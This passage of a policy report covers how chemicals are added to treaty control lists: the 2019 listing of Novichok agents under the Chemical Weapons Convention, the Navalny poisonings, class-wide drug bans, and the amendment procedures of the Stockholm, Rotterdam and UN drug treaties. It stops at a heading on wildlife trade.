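Russia's envoy called the joint proposal too narrow that day in the *Statement by H.E. Ambassador A. V. Shulgin* (2019). Russia had sent the OPCW more than 300 pages on several hundred compounds the previous May, yet the sponsors had chosen only two families. He took this as a sign of political motives and disliked the draft's reference to the OPCW's work for Britain. He also doubted that one of the chemicals given as an example existed.

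Some of this criticism was fair, since the sponsors had built their proposal around one attack and Russia's covered more kinds of agent. But Russia's version of the two families was much narrower than the sponsors', and Stewart warned that adopting it alone would leave loopholes for chemicals closely related to the Salisbury agent. The doubtful example mattered less, because an example only illustrates an entry, and laboratories had already confirmed that the Salisbury agent existed.

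Shulgin also wanted the Council to consider the two proposals together and said it had refused on a formality. He was probably referring to the treaty's timetable. The Council met on the ninetieth day after the joint proposal arrived, which was the last day it could make a recommendation, and the Director-General had not yet finished evaluating Russia's proposal.

### A vote with no clear result

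Russia could probably have got most of its proposal adopted on 25 February. The OPCW's experts had found that the fifth part did not meet the criteria for Schedule 1. Stewart said that Britain wanted changes to the preamble but had no fundamental problem with the other four parts, and that consensus on them should be achievable. The European Union (2019) urged the Council to agree on the same four. The Director-General offered to help make the Russian and joint proposals technically consistent (OPCW, *Opening Remarks of the Director-General*, 2019). But the Council voted on all five parts as a single package and did not adopt it.

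The vote exposed a gap in Article XV. The treaty provides for recommendations to adopt or reject, but has no rule for when the Council votes down a motion to adopt and takes no further action. The OPCW's staff treated the failed vote as a recommendation to reject and started the 90-day objection period. Russia replied in its *Request for Circulation of a Document* (2019) that the Council had made no recommendation and that the staff had no authority to infer one.

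On the text alone, Russia had a good point, since the Council is supposed to notify the parties of a recommendation and explain it. But if there was no recommendation, Russia's own proposal had no obvious way forward, because under Article XV a proposal reaches the Conference when a party objects to a recommendation. On 9 April, Burundi solved the problem by objecting to the rejection. The Conference's later decision, *Changes to Schedule 1 of the Annex on Chemicals* (OPCW, 2019), mentions a letter about the outcome of the Council's meeting and a party's objection to the letter, but leaves open whether the Council had recommended anything.

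Russia objected to the joint proposal on the same day as Burundi's objection. Sanders-Zakre's *Russia Challenges Changes to CWC* reported that Russia's foreign ministry called it scientifically substandard and suggested that the Conference take both proposals as a package. Britain's ambassador called the objection cynical. In *Canada alarmed by Russia's objection to banning Novichoks under Chemical Weapons Convention* (2019), Global Affairs Canada accused Russia of keeping the agents off a list of banned chemicals. This was misleading, because using them as weapons was already illegal and Russia was instead holding up declarations and inspections.

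If nobody had objected, the joint proposal would have taken effect around October 2019. The objection delayed it by about eight months, mostly because it had to wait for the Conference to meet in November.

### Why Russia joined the consensus

On 30 April Russia proposed talks with the three sponsors to merge the texts. The sponsors refused and insisted on separate decisions, but the four governments held consultations, with OPCW staff taking part. In September Russia submitted a new version without the fifth part. The American and British delegations reacted well in public, according to the CWC Coalition's *The 24th Conference of States Parties* (2019), a daily report for a network of non-governmental groups.

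During the opening debate in November, many delegations supported both proposals and none openly opposed them. On 27 November the chair put the two to the Conference together. No delegation asked to speak, and the chair adopted both with a single strike of the gavel. The CWC Coalition's *Conclusion of the general debate and the Schedule amendment decision(s)* (2019) records that this took seconds and that the delegates applauded.

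Russia had little chance of winning a vote. To block a schedule change at the Conference, it needed more than a third of the votes cast. A year earlier it had lost two votes there, by 82 to 30 on postponing investigations into who had used chemical weapons and by 99 to 27 on the budget, according to the Arms Control Association's *Russia Blocks Consensus at CWC Conference*. Its side won 27 per cent of the votes in the first and 21 per cent in the second. If Russia had forced a vote on Novichok agents, it would probably have lost again, and it would have appeared to defend the poison it was accused of using.

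Russia's position at the OPCW has weakened further since then. In 2023 the members voted it off the Executive Council for the first time, according to *For Russia, a Year of Setbacks at the OPCW* (2024), published by the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a Washington think tank. But Russia could still object to a future change, because every party has that right, whether or not it sits on the Council.

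The prospect of defeat doesn't fully explain Russia's conduct on the schedules, because Russia often prefers to be outvoted. At the same Conference, it objected to the budget, which paid for the investigations, and the United States called for a roll-call vote. The budget passed, and a Russian delegate expressed "our deepest regret", according to Qantara's *Russia loses bid to block new Syria chemical weapons probe*.

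One difference between the listing decision and the budget was that the decision blamed nobody. The OPCW's *Technical Change to Schedule 1(A) of the Annex on Chemicals* (2019), the text on the joint proposal, recalls that an unscheduled toxic chemical was used in Salisbury and that the second exposure, in Amesbury, led to a death, but it does not identify who used the chemical. Russia could accept the listing and still deny the attack. The budget, however, paid for investigators whose job was to name those responsible for chemical attacks in Syria, Russia's ally.

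Listing Novichok agents also threatened no industry, because the Scientific Advisory Board reportedly found no peaceful uses for them. Supporters of listing therefore had no equivalent of the refrigerant makers and hot countries to win over, as there had been in Kigali. The exception was the fifth part of the Russian proposal. It worried Britain, which argued that companies needed the Schedule 1 criteria to be applied consistently.

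The rival proposal also gave Moscow a success to announce. Two weeks after the Conference, foreign ministry spokeswoman Maria Zakharova described the additions as the result of proposals from Russia and three Western countries. In *Briefing by Foreign Ministry Spokesperson Maria Zakharova* (2019), she said that NATO and EU countries had developed and studied Novichok agents, and called the Skripal case a British invention. Shulgin, too, welcomed the outcome in TASS's *Russia satisfied with consensus on Novichok chemicals within OPCW*. Because Russia had its own proposal before the Conference, it could support a longer list without appearing to give in to its accusers. Russia would also have found it awkward to argue against adding Novichok agents when its own proposal contained some.

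The sponsors gave up little in return. They kept their text intact and accepted additions that Britain had been ready to support since February.

The joint proposal would probably have passed on a vote even if Russia had never made its own proposal, but Russia might then have disputed the result for years. In June 2018 a majority had voted to have the OPCW identify the users of chemical weapons in Syria. Syria refused to recognise the decision, and Zakharova was still calling the OPCW's new power illegitimate eighteen months later. Helfer's warning that states may not comply with rules they never wanted applies here. Because Russia joined the consensus, it could not easily argue that others had imposed the new entries on it.

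Kelle calls the agreement a "temporary island of cooperation" in an organisation otherwise full of conflict. The description fits because the parties agreed on which chemicals to monitor but remained as divided as before over who had used them.

### What listing changed in practice

The new entries needed no ratification, as the Director-General reminded the parties on the day of adoption in the OPCW's *Statement by the Director-General in Response to the Adoption of Two Decisions* (2019), and they became binding on 7 June 2020. But the convention has no rules on when states must declare facilities that a schedule change brings under control, so OPCW staff had to work out deadlines by analogy with the rules for states that had just joined and for new facilities. They published these deadlines in the OPCW's *Guidance for States Parties on Article VI Declaration Obligations and Inspections*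 (2020), which distinguishes four situations.

| Facility on 7 June 2020 | What its government had to do |
|---|---|
| Already declared and working with the new chemicals | Update the declaration by 2 October 2020 if details such as equipment or layout had changed |
| Not declared but already working with them | Declare it by 2 October 2020 if the work would continue in 2021, then agree inspection terms and accept a first inspection as soon as possible |
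| Already declared and planning to start such work | Give 180 days' notice of any changes to the declared details |
| Not yet declared or operating | Declare it 180 days before work begins, agree inspection terms before it opens and accept a first inspection |

From 7 June, states also had to notify the OPCW of any transfer of the new chemicals to another party. Reports on work done during the rest of 2020 were due by 31 March 2021. If inspectors found such work before that deadline, they would record it without legal consequences for the state. Full enforcement therefore began almost ten months after the entries took effect.

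National law could take longer to change. Governments had to check whether their legislation covered the additions, and some needed new rules. The American regulation dates from January 2021, and the change entered into force for Canada, one of the sponsors, on 5 February 2021, according to the Canadian government. At the end of 2020, according to the OPCW, only 119 of the 193 parties had reported laws covering all the initial measures that the convention requires.

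The OPCW's Director-General told the Council that Russia's proposals would not significantly increase the number of inspections and that existing resources could cover the training and other costs. The figures for 2020 cannot be used to test this forecast, because the pandemic cut industrial inspections from a planned 241 to 82.

It is hard to tell how many facilities the change affected. Kelle could not establish how many states had work to declare, but inferred that some did because the OPCW had added several of the chemicals to its handbook. The 2024 edition supports that inference. It covers chemicals that parties declared up to the end of 2023, and 84 of them come under the new entries, according to the *Handbook on Chemicals* from NACWC, India's national authority for the convention. Much of the declared work is probably on detection and protection, since Schedule 1 permits little else.

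Analysts identify an unknown sample by comparing its measurements with those of known chemicals, and the OPCW keeps a central database of reference data for this purpose. The Scientific Advisory Board had recommended making data on the new nerve agents available to inspectors and laboratories. The Council approved the first validated data on newly listed agents in March 2021 and more a year later. The OPCW also added the new chemicals to the software that governments use for their declarations.

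Some activities remained outside the new checks. A laboratory that makes less than 100 grams of Schedule 1 chemicals a year for research, medical or pharmaceutical purposes does not have to declare the work. Governments also do not have to declare facilities under the new entries if they dismantled the facilities before June 2020. Costanzi and Koblentz apply this second exemption to the institute at Shikhany where, according to former Soviet weapons scientists, Novichok agents were first developed. In April 2018, shortly after Britain's accusation, Russia announced that it would demolish the site, saying it had finished destroying its declared chemical weapons. If Russia completed the demolition before the entries took effect, it had no duty to declare the site under them.

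Listing the agents also did not settle Britain's older complaint that Russia had failed for years to declare weapons programmes dating from the 1970s. In August 2020, less than three months after the change took effect, the Russian opposition leader Alexei Navalny was poisoned with a related nerve agent that was still not on any schedule.

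## What is the status of things that are not yet on the list?

A list can give the wrong impression that anything it leaves out is allowed. Under the legal maxim *expressio unius est exclusio alterius*, a text that names some things is presumed to exclude the rest. If a treaty names 40 poisons, a reader may conclude that a forty-first is legal. Campaigns to add an item can strengthen this impression, as Canada's complaint about Novichok agents did in 2019.

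Substances not listed in the Montreal Protocol are permitted under it, which is why manufacturers could lawfully replace CFCs with HFCs. An unlisted chemical is not necessarily permitted under the Chemical Weapons Convention, because the convention's ban does not depend on its list.

### A ban defined by purpose

Article II of the convention, as the OPCW publishes it, defines chemical weapons as toxic chemicals and their precursors (the ingredients for making them), "except where intended for purposes not prohibited under this Convention". The exception applies only if the types and quantities fit those purposes. This definition by purpose is called the general-purpose criterion. A toxic chemical is any chemical that can kill, temporarily incapacitate or permanently harm people or animals through its action on life processes, whatever its origin and however it is made.

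The convention permits four kinds of purpose:

- peaceful ones such as industry, farming, research and medicine
- protection against toxic chemicals
- military uses that do not rely on toxicity
- law enforcement, including riot control

Chlorine shows how the test works. A water company may keep tonnes of it, because disinfecting water is a peaceful purpose and the quantity fits that purpose. If an air force drops a cylinder of the same gas on people, it has used a chemical weapon, even though chlorine is on none of the three schedules. In January 2026 OPCW investigators found reasonable grounds to believe that a Syrian air force helicopter had dropped a chlorine cylinder on Kafr Zeita in 2016. The attack injured 35 people and affected dozens more, according to the OPCW's *Opening Statement by the Director-General to the Executive Council* (2026).

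The quantity test catches false claims about purpose. A laboratory that tests gas masks needs very little nerve agent, so a government that made tonnes of it could not plausibly call the work protective.

By the same reasoning, the Novichok agent used in Salisbury in March 2018 was already a chemical weapon, 20 months before the parties agreed to list it. Costanzi and Koblentz describe the criterion as a pillar of the treaty's resilience because it prohibits purposes rather than particular technologies.

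The convention's definition of a chemical weapons factory also has a catch-all. It covers plants that make Schedule 1 chemicals, and plants that make any other chemical that could be used as a weapon and has no permitted use above one tonne a year in the country concerned. A government therefore can't escape the rules on weapons factories by inventing a new agent. But the definition leaves out plants that can make less than a tonne, so it was plainly written to cover production for armies rather than the small amounts an assassin would need.

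### What listing adds

Article II describes the schedules as lists for verification, so they set the scope of inspection rather than the scope of the ban. The table shows what changes when the parties add an unlisted chemical to Schedule 1.

| Activity | Chemical on no schedule | Same chemical on Schedule 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Using it to kill someone | Illegal | Illegal |
| Stockpiling it as a weapon | Illegal | Illegal |
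| Making a little to test protective equipment | Legal, with no routine declaration | Legal only under the Schedule 1 rules, with declaration and inspection |
| Making it for an industrial product | Legal | Illegal |
| Sending it to a laboratory in another member state | Legal, with no notice to the OPCW | Legal for a few purposes, with notice to the OPCW |

In the fourth row, listing affects more than inspection. States may use Schedule 1 chemicals only for research, medicine, pharmaceuticals and protection, so listing removes some purposes that Article II would otherwise allow. Scheduling a tear gas would also affect the police, because the gas would no longer count as a riot control agent, which the convention defines as a chemical that is not on any schedule and whose irritating effects soon wear off.

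Routine checks also cover some unlisted chemicals. Factories that make large amounts of unscheduled organic chemicals must declare themselves and may be inspected, but the thresholds start at tens of tonnes, far more than a secret laboratory would need.

A list is useful in practice mainly because inspectors can identify a substance in a sample but cannot measure what its owner meant to do with it. Under the general-purpose criterion alone, if inspectors find an unlisted nerve agent in a laboratory, the staff can say they were studying antidotes, and the inspectors have to judge whether that is true. Once the agent is on Schedule 1, failing to declare the work can be a violation in itself. Customs officers and export licensing offices also know what to look for once an agent is listed.

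The worry about lists has some force here, because officials who carry out a treaty day to day may come to treat the list as the whole treaty. Kelle notes that people in general oversight jobs favour lists, and asks how they are supposed to recognise a chemical weapon that no list mentions. He also points out that the negotiators of the 1980s were thinking mainly of wars between states. He recommended that the parties use their 2023 review conference to reaffirm the general-purpose criterion and make clear that it applies beyond such wars, but the conference ended without an agreed final document.

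The Biological and Toxin Weapons Convention of 1972 has the opposite problem. It bans germs and toxins "of types and in quantities" that have no peaceful justification. It has no schedules, so nobody can claim that an unlisted toxin is permitted, but it also has no inspectors to find out who is breaking the ban. The Lieber Institute's *The Alleged Poisoning of Alexei Navalny* (2026), an analysis by the lawyer Barry de Vries, explains that a member that suspects another of cheating can ask for voluntary consultations or complain to the UN Security Council, where five countries have a veto.

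### Family entries and single-item entries

An entry on a schedule can name one chemical or describe a family. A family entry states what the members have in common and which parts of the molecule may vary, so it covers compounds that nobody has made yet.

The 2019 changes included both kinds. Kelle estimates that the family descriptions in the proposal by the United States, Canada and the Netherlands cover about 300 billion possible compounds. One of the entries from Russia's proposal covers a single compound.

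The large number is a matter of combinations. The description leaves four parts of the molecule open. Two of them can each take 880 forms. The other two are interchangeable and have 879 possible forms each, which makes 386,760 different pairs. The total is:

880 × 880 × 386,760 ≈ 299.5 billion

This number leaves out some variations that the wording also allows. Kelle writes that there is no theoretical limit if those are included. Almost none of these compounds have been made.

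Russia's version of the same two families would have covered seven compounds. Russia objected that the sponsors' wording was so broad that it could include substances of fairly low toxicity. It also complained that two families were too few. These objections are compatible, since a proposal can include too many members of one family and miss another family.

The argument for a broad entry, which underlies Britain's warning about loopholes, is that a weapons maker can see from a narrow one how little he has to change to avoid it. A broad description covers dangerous related chemicals without anyone having to find and test them first or publish a catalogue of the worst ones. The Director-General's evaluation found no obstacle to putting either family on Schedule 1.

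The entry's broad wording also did little harm in this case, because the OPCW's scientific advisers had found no use for these chemicals. Even if the entry includes a million harmless compounds, nobody wants to make them. The same wording would do much more harm in a field where companies were looking for medicines.

Some of the compounds in the two proposals were already on Schedule 2, because an older entry for a family of chemicals happened to cover them. They were therefore subject to inspection even though the entry did not name them. Adding them to Schedule 1 placed them under stricter rules.

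Family entries are harder to use, however. A customs officer can check a shipping document against a list of names but can't easily tell whether an unfamiliar name belongs to a family, although a chemist can work it out from the chemical's structure. Kelle reports that researchers have designed software to do this automatically, but governments would still need a version that non-chemists can use and would have to agree to rely on it.

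The Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *Bringing “Novichok” nerve agents under control* summarises a recommendation that Koblentz and his co-authors made after the new schedules had missed an agent. They still think that both the schedules and the Australia Group, a set of countries that coordinate their export controls, should list whole families of agents instead of adding each overlooked agent separately.

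### The 2020 poisoning of Alexei Navalny

Navalny fell ill on a flight from Siberia on 20 August 2020, 74 days after the new entries took effect, and was flown to Berlin for treatment. Laboratories in Germany, France and Sweden each concluded that he had been poisoned with a nerve agent of the Novichok group. At Germany's request, the OPCW took its own samples, and it confirmed the finding on 6 October (Masterson, 2020, *Novichok Used in Russia, OPCW Finds*).

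The agent was not on any schedule. According to Kelle, it combined features of several chemicals that the parties had just listed but fit none of the entries. The parties' descriptions covered hundreds of billions of compounds but missed a related one that someone was prepared to use. Kelle concludes that no list will ever be complete, however long or sophisticated.

The agent's absence from the schedules did not make the poisoning lawful, and does not seem to have been what protected those responsible. In October 2021 Britain and 44 other countries used the convention's clarification procedure to put four questions to Russia. Russia replied with a long compilation of documents, which Kelle writes did not address the questions, and accused France, Germany, Sweden and Britain of misusing the convention for political ends. The next month 55 countries repeated the request. There had still been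 no official investigation by December, according to Jakob's *Chemical arms control and disarmament*, a review of 2021 for the Stockholm peace research institute SIPRI.

The questioners could also have demanded a challenge inspection, in which the OPCW visits a site at short notice and the host government has to let it in. The convention gives every party this right, but no state has ever used it. Kelle doubts that an inspection would have identified the poisoner and thinks it would have divided the parties further. Both problems would have existed even if the agent had been on Schedule 1.

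The timing alone is poor evidence that the poisoners chose this agent because it was unlisted. Soviet chemists had developed several families of Novichok agents decades earlier, so the poison need not have been a response to the new entries. Using an unlisted agent would not have given the poisoners a legal defence either. A more plausible advantage would have been that laboratories had less reference data for it, but they identified it within weeks.

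### The frog toxin

Navalny died in an Arctic penal colony on 16 February 2024. Russia said he died of natural causes. On 14 February 2026, Britain, Sweden, France, Germany and the Netherlands announced that their laboratories had found epibatidine, a toxin from South American frogs, in samples from his body. The Government of Sweden's *Joint statement by The UK, Sweden, France, Germany, and The Netherlands* (2026) says that poisoning was highly likely to have caused his death and that the toxin does not occur naturally in Russia.

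Epibatidine is not on the schedules, which include only two toxins, ricin and saxitoxin. The five governments nevertheless told the OPCW's Director-General that Russia had broken the Chemical Weapons Convention. He replied on 2 March that any toxic chemical used to kill or harm people through its toxicity counts as a chemical weapon, whether it comes from an animal or a laboratory. The convention would therefore apply if the five governments' findings were right, though he did not confirm them.

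Russia argued that toxins such as epibatidine belong under the Biological and Toxin Weapons Convention, not that unlisted poisons are permitted. Meduza's *Russia formally rejects Navalny poisoning allegations* (2026) reports that Russia's envoy to the OPCW, Vladimir Tarabrin, called the accusations absurd and said such toxins "cannot be a subject of discussion within the OPCW".

This is a weak reading of the law. Article II covers toxic chemicals "regardless of their origin", and the negotiators would not have put ricin and saxitoxin on Schedule 1 if toxins fell outside the convention. The two treaties overlap, and de Vries concludes that epibatidine comes under both. But Russia would benefit if others accepted the argument, because the case would move from an organisation with laboratories and inspectors to the Security Council, where Russia has a veto.

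Tarabrin discussed the toxin at the OPCW anyway. In a March speech to the Executive Council, *Выступление постоянного представителя Российской Федерации при ОЗХО* (2026), he called the poisoning an invention. He said that Russia had no motive, because Navalny was already in prison and out of public life, and that American and British researchers had worked out how to make the toxin. The second point shows that other countries could have produced it, but does not explain how it would have reached a prisoner in a Russian penal colony. Russia was still denying the accusations in November 2026, when its deputy envoy, Azar Dzhioev, said that the countries accusing it had no convincing evidence and were manipulating facts, according to Lenta.ru's *Россия ответила на обвинения в применении химоружия* (2026).

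The five governments are not known to have proposed adding epibatidine to the schedules. Meduza's *Europe says it has proof Russia fatally poisoned Alexey Navalny* describes their letter to the Director-General as a notice of a breach, apparently without a formal request for an inspection. In his March statement, the Director-General reviewed the correspondence and the toxin's history but mentioned no proposal to list it. ABC News' *UK sanctions Russian labs and people over chemical weapons* (2026) reported that in July Britain imposed sanctions on seven people and two Russian scientific institutes that it linked to epibatidine and to the Salisbury agent. Britain treated both poisons as chemical weapons, although only the Salisbury agent was by then on a schedule, Schedule 1.

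Listing the toxin would have some value. De Vries points out that the annexes leave out many toxins, so they escape routine declaration and inspection. But listing it would probably not have saved Navalny, because a state that makes poison for an assassination will not declare it and needs only a tiny amount. Marc-Michael Blum, a former OPCW official, told Meduza that the toxin had probably come from an ordinary chemical laboratory and that an inspection was unlikely to find much. He also thought it too difficult and expensive to make for battlefield use. Researchers once studied it as a possible painkiller but, according to the Director-General, gave up because the safe dose was too close to the dangerous one.

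Russia has twice had the opportunity to argue that an unlisted poison is lawful, but in the records of both disputes it relied on other defences. This is fairly good evidence that the general-purpose criterion prevents people, or at least diplomats, from inferring that unlisted poisons are allowed. It is weaker evidence of deterrence, since the criterion did not stop whoever carried out the poisonings.

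### Closing a gap by interpretation

A general ban can also have gaps, usually in its exceptions. The largest gap in the Chemical Weapons Convention is its exception for law enforcement. Police may use CS, a common tear gas, for riot control, but the convention forbids armies to use it as a method of warfare. The OPCW has confirmed CS in several samples from the battlefield in Ukraine, although it did not say in those reports who had used it.

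The treaty's negotiators never defined "law enforcement". The CWC Coalition describes the term as one of several deliberate ambiguities that helped them reach consensus. The ambiguity also left the gap that the OPCW's members tried to close in 2021, when they ruled out using aerosols of sedatives, anaesthetics and similar drugs for law enforcement.

The parties could not easily have solved this by adding chemicals to the schedules. Many of the substances are medicines, and Schedule 1 would have put hospital suppliers under rules meant for nerve agents. There were also too many of them to list. In 2008 the OPCW's scientific advisers warned that faster drug discovery was producing many new compounds that act selectively on the central nervous system. In 2003 they had judged it unlikely that anyone would find such a compound with a wide enough margin of safety to use on a crowd.

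Governments took years to agree even on a name for the category. They first spoke of "incapacitants", which described what the user hoped the chemical would do. In 2014 Australia proposed "central nervous system-acting chemicals" because it thought the older term was limiting the debate. Australia, Switzerland and the United States then prepared the text that became the 2021 decision.

Like an entry for a family of chemicals, the decision covers drugs that nobody has discovered yet, but it defines what it covers by conduct instead of chemistry. Because it is an interpretation, parties that disagree can dispute it more easily than an addition to the schedules, which binds every party.

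### Drug laws and designed substitutes

People who sell recreational drugs have a stronger reason to design around a list than governments do. The UN drug treaties of 1961 and 1971 control substances mainly by listing them, and most national laws do the same. A chemist who slightly alters a listed drug may get one that has a similar effect and is legal to sell until the authorities ban it too. The UN Office on Drugs and Crime (UNODC) calls such products new psychoactive substances. By 2023 governments had reported more than 1,200 of them to its early warning system.

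Many governments have responded with class-wide bans, which are the same thing as family entries. In February 2018 the United States temporarily placed all unlisted relatives of fentanyl, a powerful synthetic opioid, in its strictest category, and it made the ban permanent in July 2025. China has controlled fentanyl-type drugs as a class since May 2019. Britain banned some nitazenes, a different family of synthetic opioids, by name in 2024, then switched to a general description of the family in January 2025.

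These bans seem to have stopped one kind of evasion without reducing the overall supply of opioids. New fentanyl variants became much rarer in American police seizures after 2018, and direct shipments of finished fentanyl from China declined after 2019. But Mexican traffickers made fentanyl itself, which had been a controlled drug for decades, from imported ingredients, and American deaths from synthetic opioids kept rising for several years. Nitazenes also began to spread in this period, and the bans did not cover them because they are outside the fentanyl family. Other things changed at the same time, including traffickers' costs and methods, so it is hard to say how much of this the class-wide bans caused.

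Some countries have tried broader wording. Under an American law of 1986, prosecutors can treat an unlisted substance as a banned drug if someone intends it for human consumption and it is "substantially similar" to a listed drug in structure and in actual or intended effect. The law does not define how similar is enough, so two chemists can disagree about the same pair of molecules, and a seller may not know which chemist a jury will believe. In *McFadden v. United States* (2015), the Supreme Court rejected the argument that the law was too vague, but required prosecutors to prove that the defendant either knew the substance was controlled or knew the features that made it an analogue.

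Britain's Psychoactive Substances Act of 2016 prohibits the supply of any substance that affects a person's mental state by stimulating or depressing the central nervous system, rather than listing banned drugs. It exempts alcohol, nicotine, caffeine, medicines and ordinary food. Like the general-purpose criterion, it bans everything outside its exceptions, but the ban depends on a substance's effect as well as the seller's purpose. The Home Office reviewed the law in 2018 and found that shops had largely stopped selling these drugs openly. Some of the trade had moved to street dealers, and use continued among homeless people and other vulnerable groups.

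Scientists object to class-wide bans for a different reason. A description broad enough to cover every dangerous relative of fentanyl also covers compounds that have no effect on the body, and perhaps some that could become painkillers or overdose antidotes. American researchers needed the same demanding registration to study these compounds as to study heroin, and many argued that this would discourage work on the substances the authorities knew least about. When Congress made the fentanyl ban permanent, it also simplified the registration rules for research.

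## How do other treaties add items, and why are some additions blocked?

Governments eventually added both HFCs and Novichok agents to the treaty lists, so we can learn little from these two cases about how additions fail. Five other regimes, covering persistent pollutants, trade in hazardous chemicals, recreational drugs, trade in wildlife and dumping at sea, have a more mixed record. Some add new items at almost every meeting. But a handful of governments have kept white asbestos off the hazardous chemicals list for twenty years, and most parties to the dumping treaty have not ratified an addition they approved in 2013.

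### Persistent pollutants

The Stockholm Convention, in force since 17 May 2004, covers harmful chemicals that last for years in the environment, build up in living tissue and travel long distances. Parties must eliminate the chemicals in Annex A, restrict those in Annex B and minimise accidental releases of those in Annex C. The original annexes contained 12 pollutants, including DDT and PCBs.

Any party can nominate another chemical. A committee of 31 experts, chosen by governments from the UN's five regions, reviews it in three stages, as Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Summary report, 29 September* (2025) explains. The committee checks the chemical against the treaty's scientific criteria, then writes a risk profile to decide whether its spread is harmful enough to justify global action. Finally, it studies possible controls and their social and economic costs, and recommends which annex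 of the treaty should list the chemical. The committee tries to reach consensus but can vote, as it did on the pesticide endosulfan.

The Conference of the Parties makes the final decision. It too must seek consensus, but as a last resort three-quarters of the parties present and voting can adopt a listing. The listing then binds every party that does not refuse it in writing within a year of the UN's formal notice. A state can also declare on joining that each new listing will bind it only once it ratifies that listing. Twenty have done so, including Australia, Canada, China, India and Russia, according to the International Environmental Agreements Database's *Amendments to Annexes A, B and C to the Stockholm Convention*.

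The most recent additions include medium-chain chlorinated paraffins (MCCPs), a family of industrial chemicals used to make plastics flexible and in metal-cutting fluids. The early dates below come from a British government page, *Persistent organic pollutants (POPs) policy information*, and the last two from the United Nations' *Amendments to Annex A* (2025).

| Step | Date |
|---|---|
| Britain nominates MCCPs | April 2021 |
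| Committee finds that they meet the scientific criteria | January 2022 |
| Committee adopts the risk profile | September 2022 |
| Committee adopts its evaluation of possible controls | October 2023 |
| Committee settles its recommendation, with exemptions | September 2024 |
| Conference adopts the listing | May 2025 |
| UN notifies the parties | 16 December 2025 |
| Listing takes effect, except for states that refuse it or must ratify it first | 16 December 2026 |

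The process takes five years and eight months. The committee needed an extra year because it could not yet say exactly which paraffins the entry should cover. Another seven months passed between the conference's decision and the UN's notice, and the one-year opt-out period could not start until then. Even after December 2026, countries that register for exemptions may allow MCCPs in some metalworking fluids until 2036 and in some spare parts until 2041, twenty years after Britain's nomination.

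The conference has approved all 25 of the committee's recommended additions, which brings the total to 37. The three newest, added in 2025, are MCCPs, the pesticide chlorpyrifos and a group of long-chain fluorinated chemicals.

This perfect record is less impressive than it looks, because the conference often weakens the listings it approves. It listed chlorpyrifos with 22 exemptions, according to Down To Earth's *Countries list hazardous chlorpyrifos for elimination with 22 exemptions under Stockholm Convention*. The committee had never considered some of the exemptions granted in 2025. Committee member Timo Seppälä of Finland said several governments had examined their own uses of the chemicals only after the committee had finished. IPEN, a network of campaign groups, complained that countries had added exemptions "just in case". The conference also reopened its 2023 listing of UV-328,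 a plastics additive, to allow one more use.

Some large economies have also stayed outside many of the additions. Bélanger and Morin (2023), in *Treaty amendment procedures*, found that Australia had accepted none of the 20 new substances they counted, while India had accepted eight and China eleven.

Disagreement within the committee can also delay an addition. In October 2025, members from India, China and the Maldives objected to the risk profile for brominated dioxins, a family of up to 4,200 possible compounds, most of which nobody has tested. Many other members wanted to go ahead because the compounds resemble dioxins already on the list. The committee postponed the decision, although its rules would have allowed a vote.

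### Trade in hazardous chemicals

The Rotterdam Convention, also in force since 2004, requires much less of its members and bans nothing. Once a chemical is listed in Annex III, each government states whether it will accept imports, and exporting countries must respect that decision. Lawyers call this prior informed consent.

Under the Rotterdam Convention, a scientific committee recommends additions to the annex, and the conference can adopt them only by consensus, with no fallback to a vote. Parties cannot opt out of additions. Once the conference agrees, an addition can take effect quickly. Its 2025 decision to list the pesticide carbosulfan bound every party on 22 October, less than six months after the meeting.

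The conference has considered listing chrysotile, or white asbestos, since 2006. It is used in cement pipes and roofing, and like every kind of asbestos it causes cancer. The scientific committee found that it met the criteria, and most governments agreed, but Canada, India, Iran, Kyrgyzstan, Peru, Russia and Ukraine blocked the listing in 2006. The objectors in 2011 included Canada, Kazakhstan, Kyrgyzstan, Ukraine and Vietnam (Insurance Journal, 2011). In 2023 they were India, Kazakhstan, Kyrgyzstan, Pakistan, Russia and Zimbabwe, according to the anti-asbestos campaigner Kazan-Allen in *UN Convention Defiled*. The listing failed again in 2025.

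Countries object to listing chrysotile mainly for commercial reasons. One newspaper estimate put the chrysotile trade at $600 million a year in 2005, and the objectors include countries that mine it and countries that build with it. Listing would not stop a sale to a willing buyer, but exporters have reason to fear that an official hazard notice would deter buyers. Canada's conduct supports this explanation. It objected while it still had mines, stopped after they closed, and banned asbestos in 2018. The medical evidence against chrysotile was already strong when Canada was blocking the listing.

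In 2017, supporters proposed changing the rule so that a 75 per cent majority could add a chemical, but governments opposed to listing asbestos also blocked that proposal, according to Hazards, a British magazine on workplace safety. Another reform failed in 2023. At the 2025 meeting, the parties adopted a decision on making the convention more effective, but Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Summary report, 28 April* (2025) describes it as mostly about helping scientific committee members take part.

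In theory, three-quarters of the parties could vote to amend the main text, including the consensus rule. But such an amendment takes effect only after three-quarters of the parties ratify it, and then only for those that have. A conference can't easily use one voting rule for some members and another for the rest.

Blocked chemicals are sometimes added later. Carbosulfan and some formulations of fenthion, both pesticides, were blocked in 2022 but added in 2025. They were the only two of the ten candidates to be added that year. The eight that failed included mercury and the fumigant methyl bromide, even though other treaties already control both.

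### Recreational drugs

The UN drug treaties of 1961 and 1971 have the fastest procedure of the five. The World Health Organization (WHO) reviews a substance and recommends a schedule. The Commission on Narcotic Drugs, made up of 53 elected states, then decides. A simple majority is enough under the 1961 treaty, while the 1971 treaty requires two-thirds of the commission's members, or 36 votes. The decision applies to all parties, including the many without a seat on the commission.

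On 27 November 2025, WHO's experts recommended placing three substances under international control, according to the European Commission. The UN Commission on Narcotic Drugs agreed in March 2026, as UNODC's *Three NPS placed under international control* (2026) reports, and the UN notified governments on 29 May. Two of the substances, both nitazenes, came under the 1961 treaty's controls that day, six months after the recommendation. The third, a synthetic cannabinoid, came under the 1971 treaty's controls on 25 November, because that treaty gives governments 180 days to prepare.

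A party that objects to a decision can ask the UN's Economic and Social Council to review it, but the new controls stay in force during the review. By contrast, Russia's objection delayed the Novichok listing. The 1971 treaty also lets a party declare that exceptional circumstances prevent it from applying the full controls, though it must still apply a minimum set.

The commission acts quickly on each substance, but the lists have not kept up with the market. It added six substances in 2025 and three in 2026, when governments had already reported more than 1,200. Many of those are no longer sold or do little harm, so the gap is smaller than it looks, but the commission is clearly selecting only a few substances from many.

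The procedure also makes it easier to add a substance than to remove one. After a long scientific review, WHO recommended keeping coca leaf in Schedule I of the 1961 treaty. WHO explains that the commission did not have to vote because the recommendation meant no change. According to *Progress amidst uncertainty* (2026), a report by IDPC, a network of drug policy groups, most delegations avoided divisive questions at the session and left it to civil society to raise the coca decision.

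### Trade in wildlife

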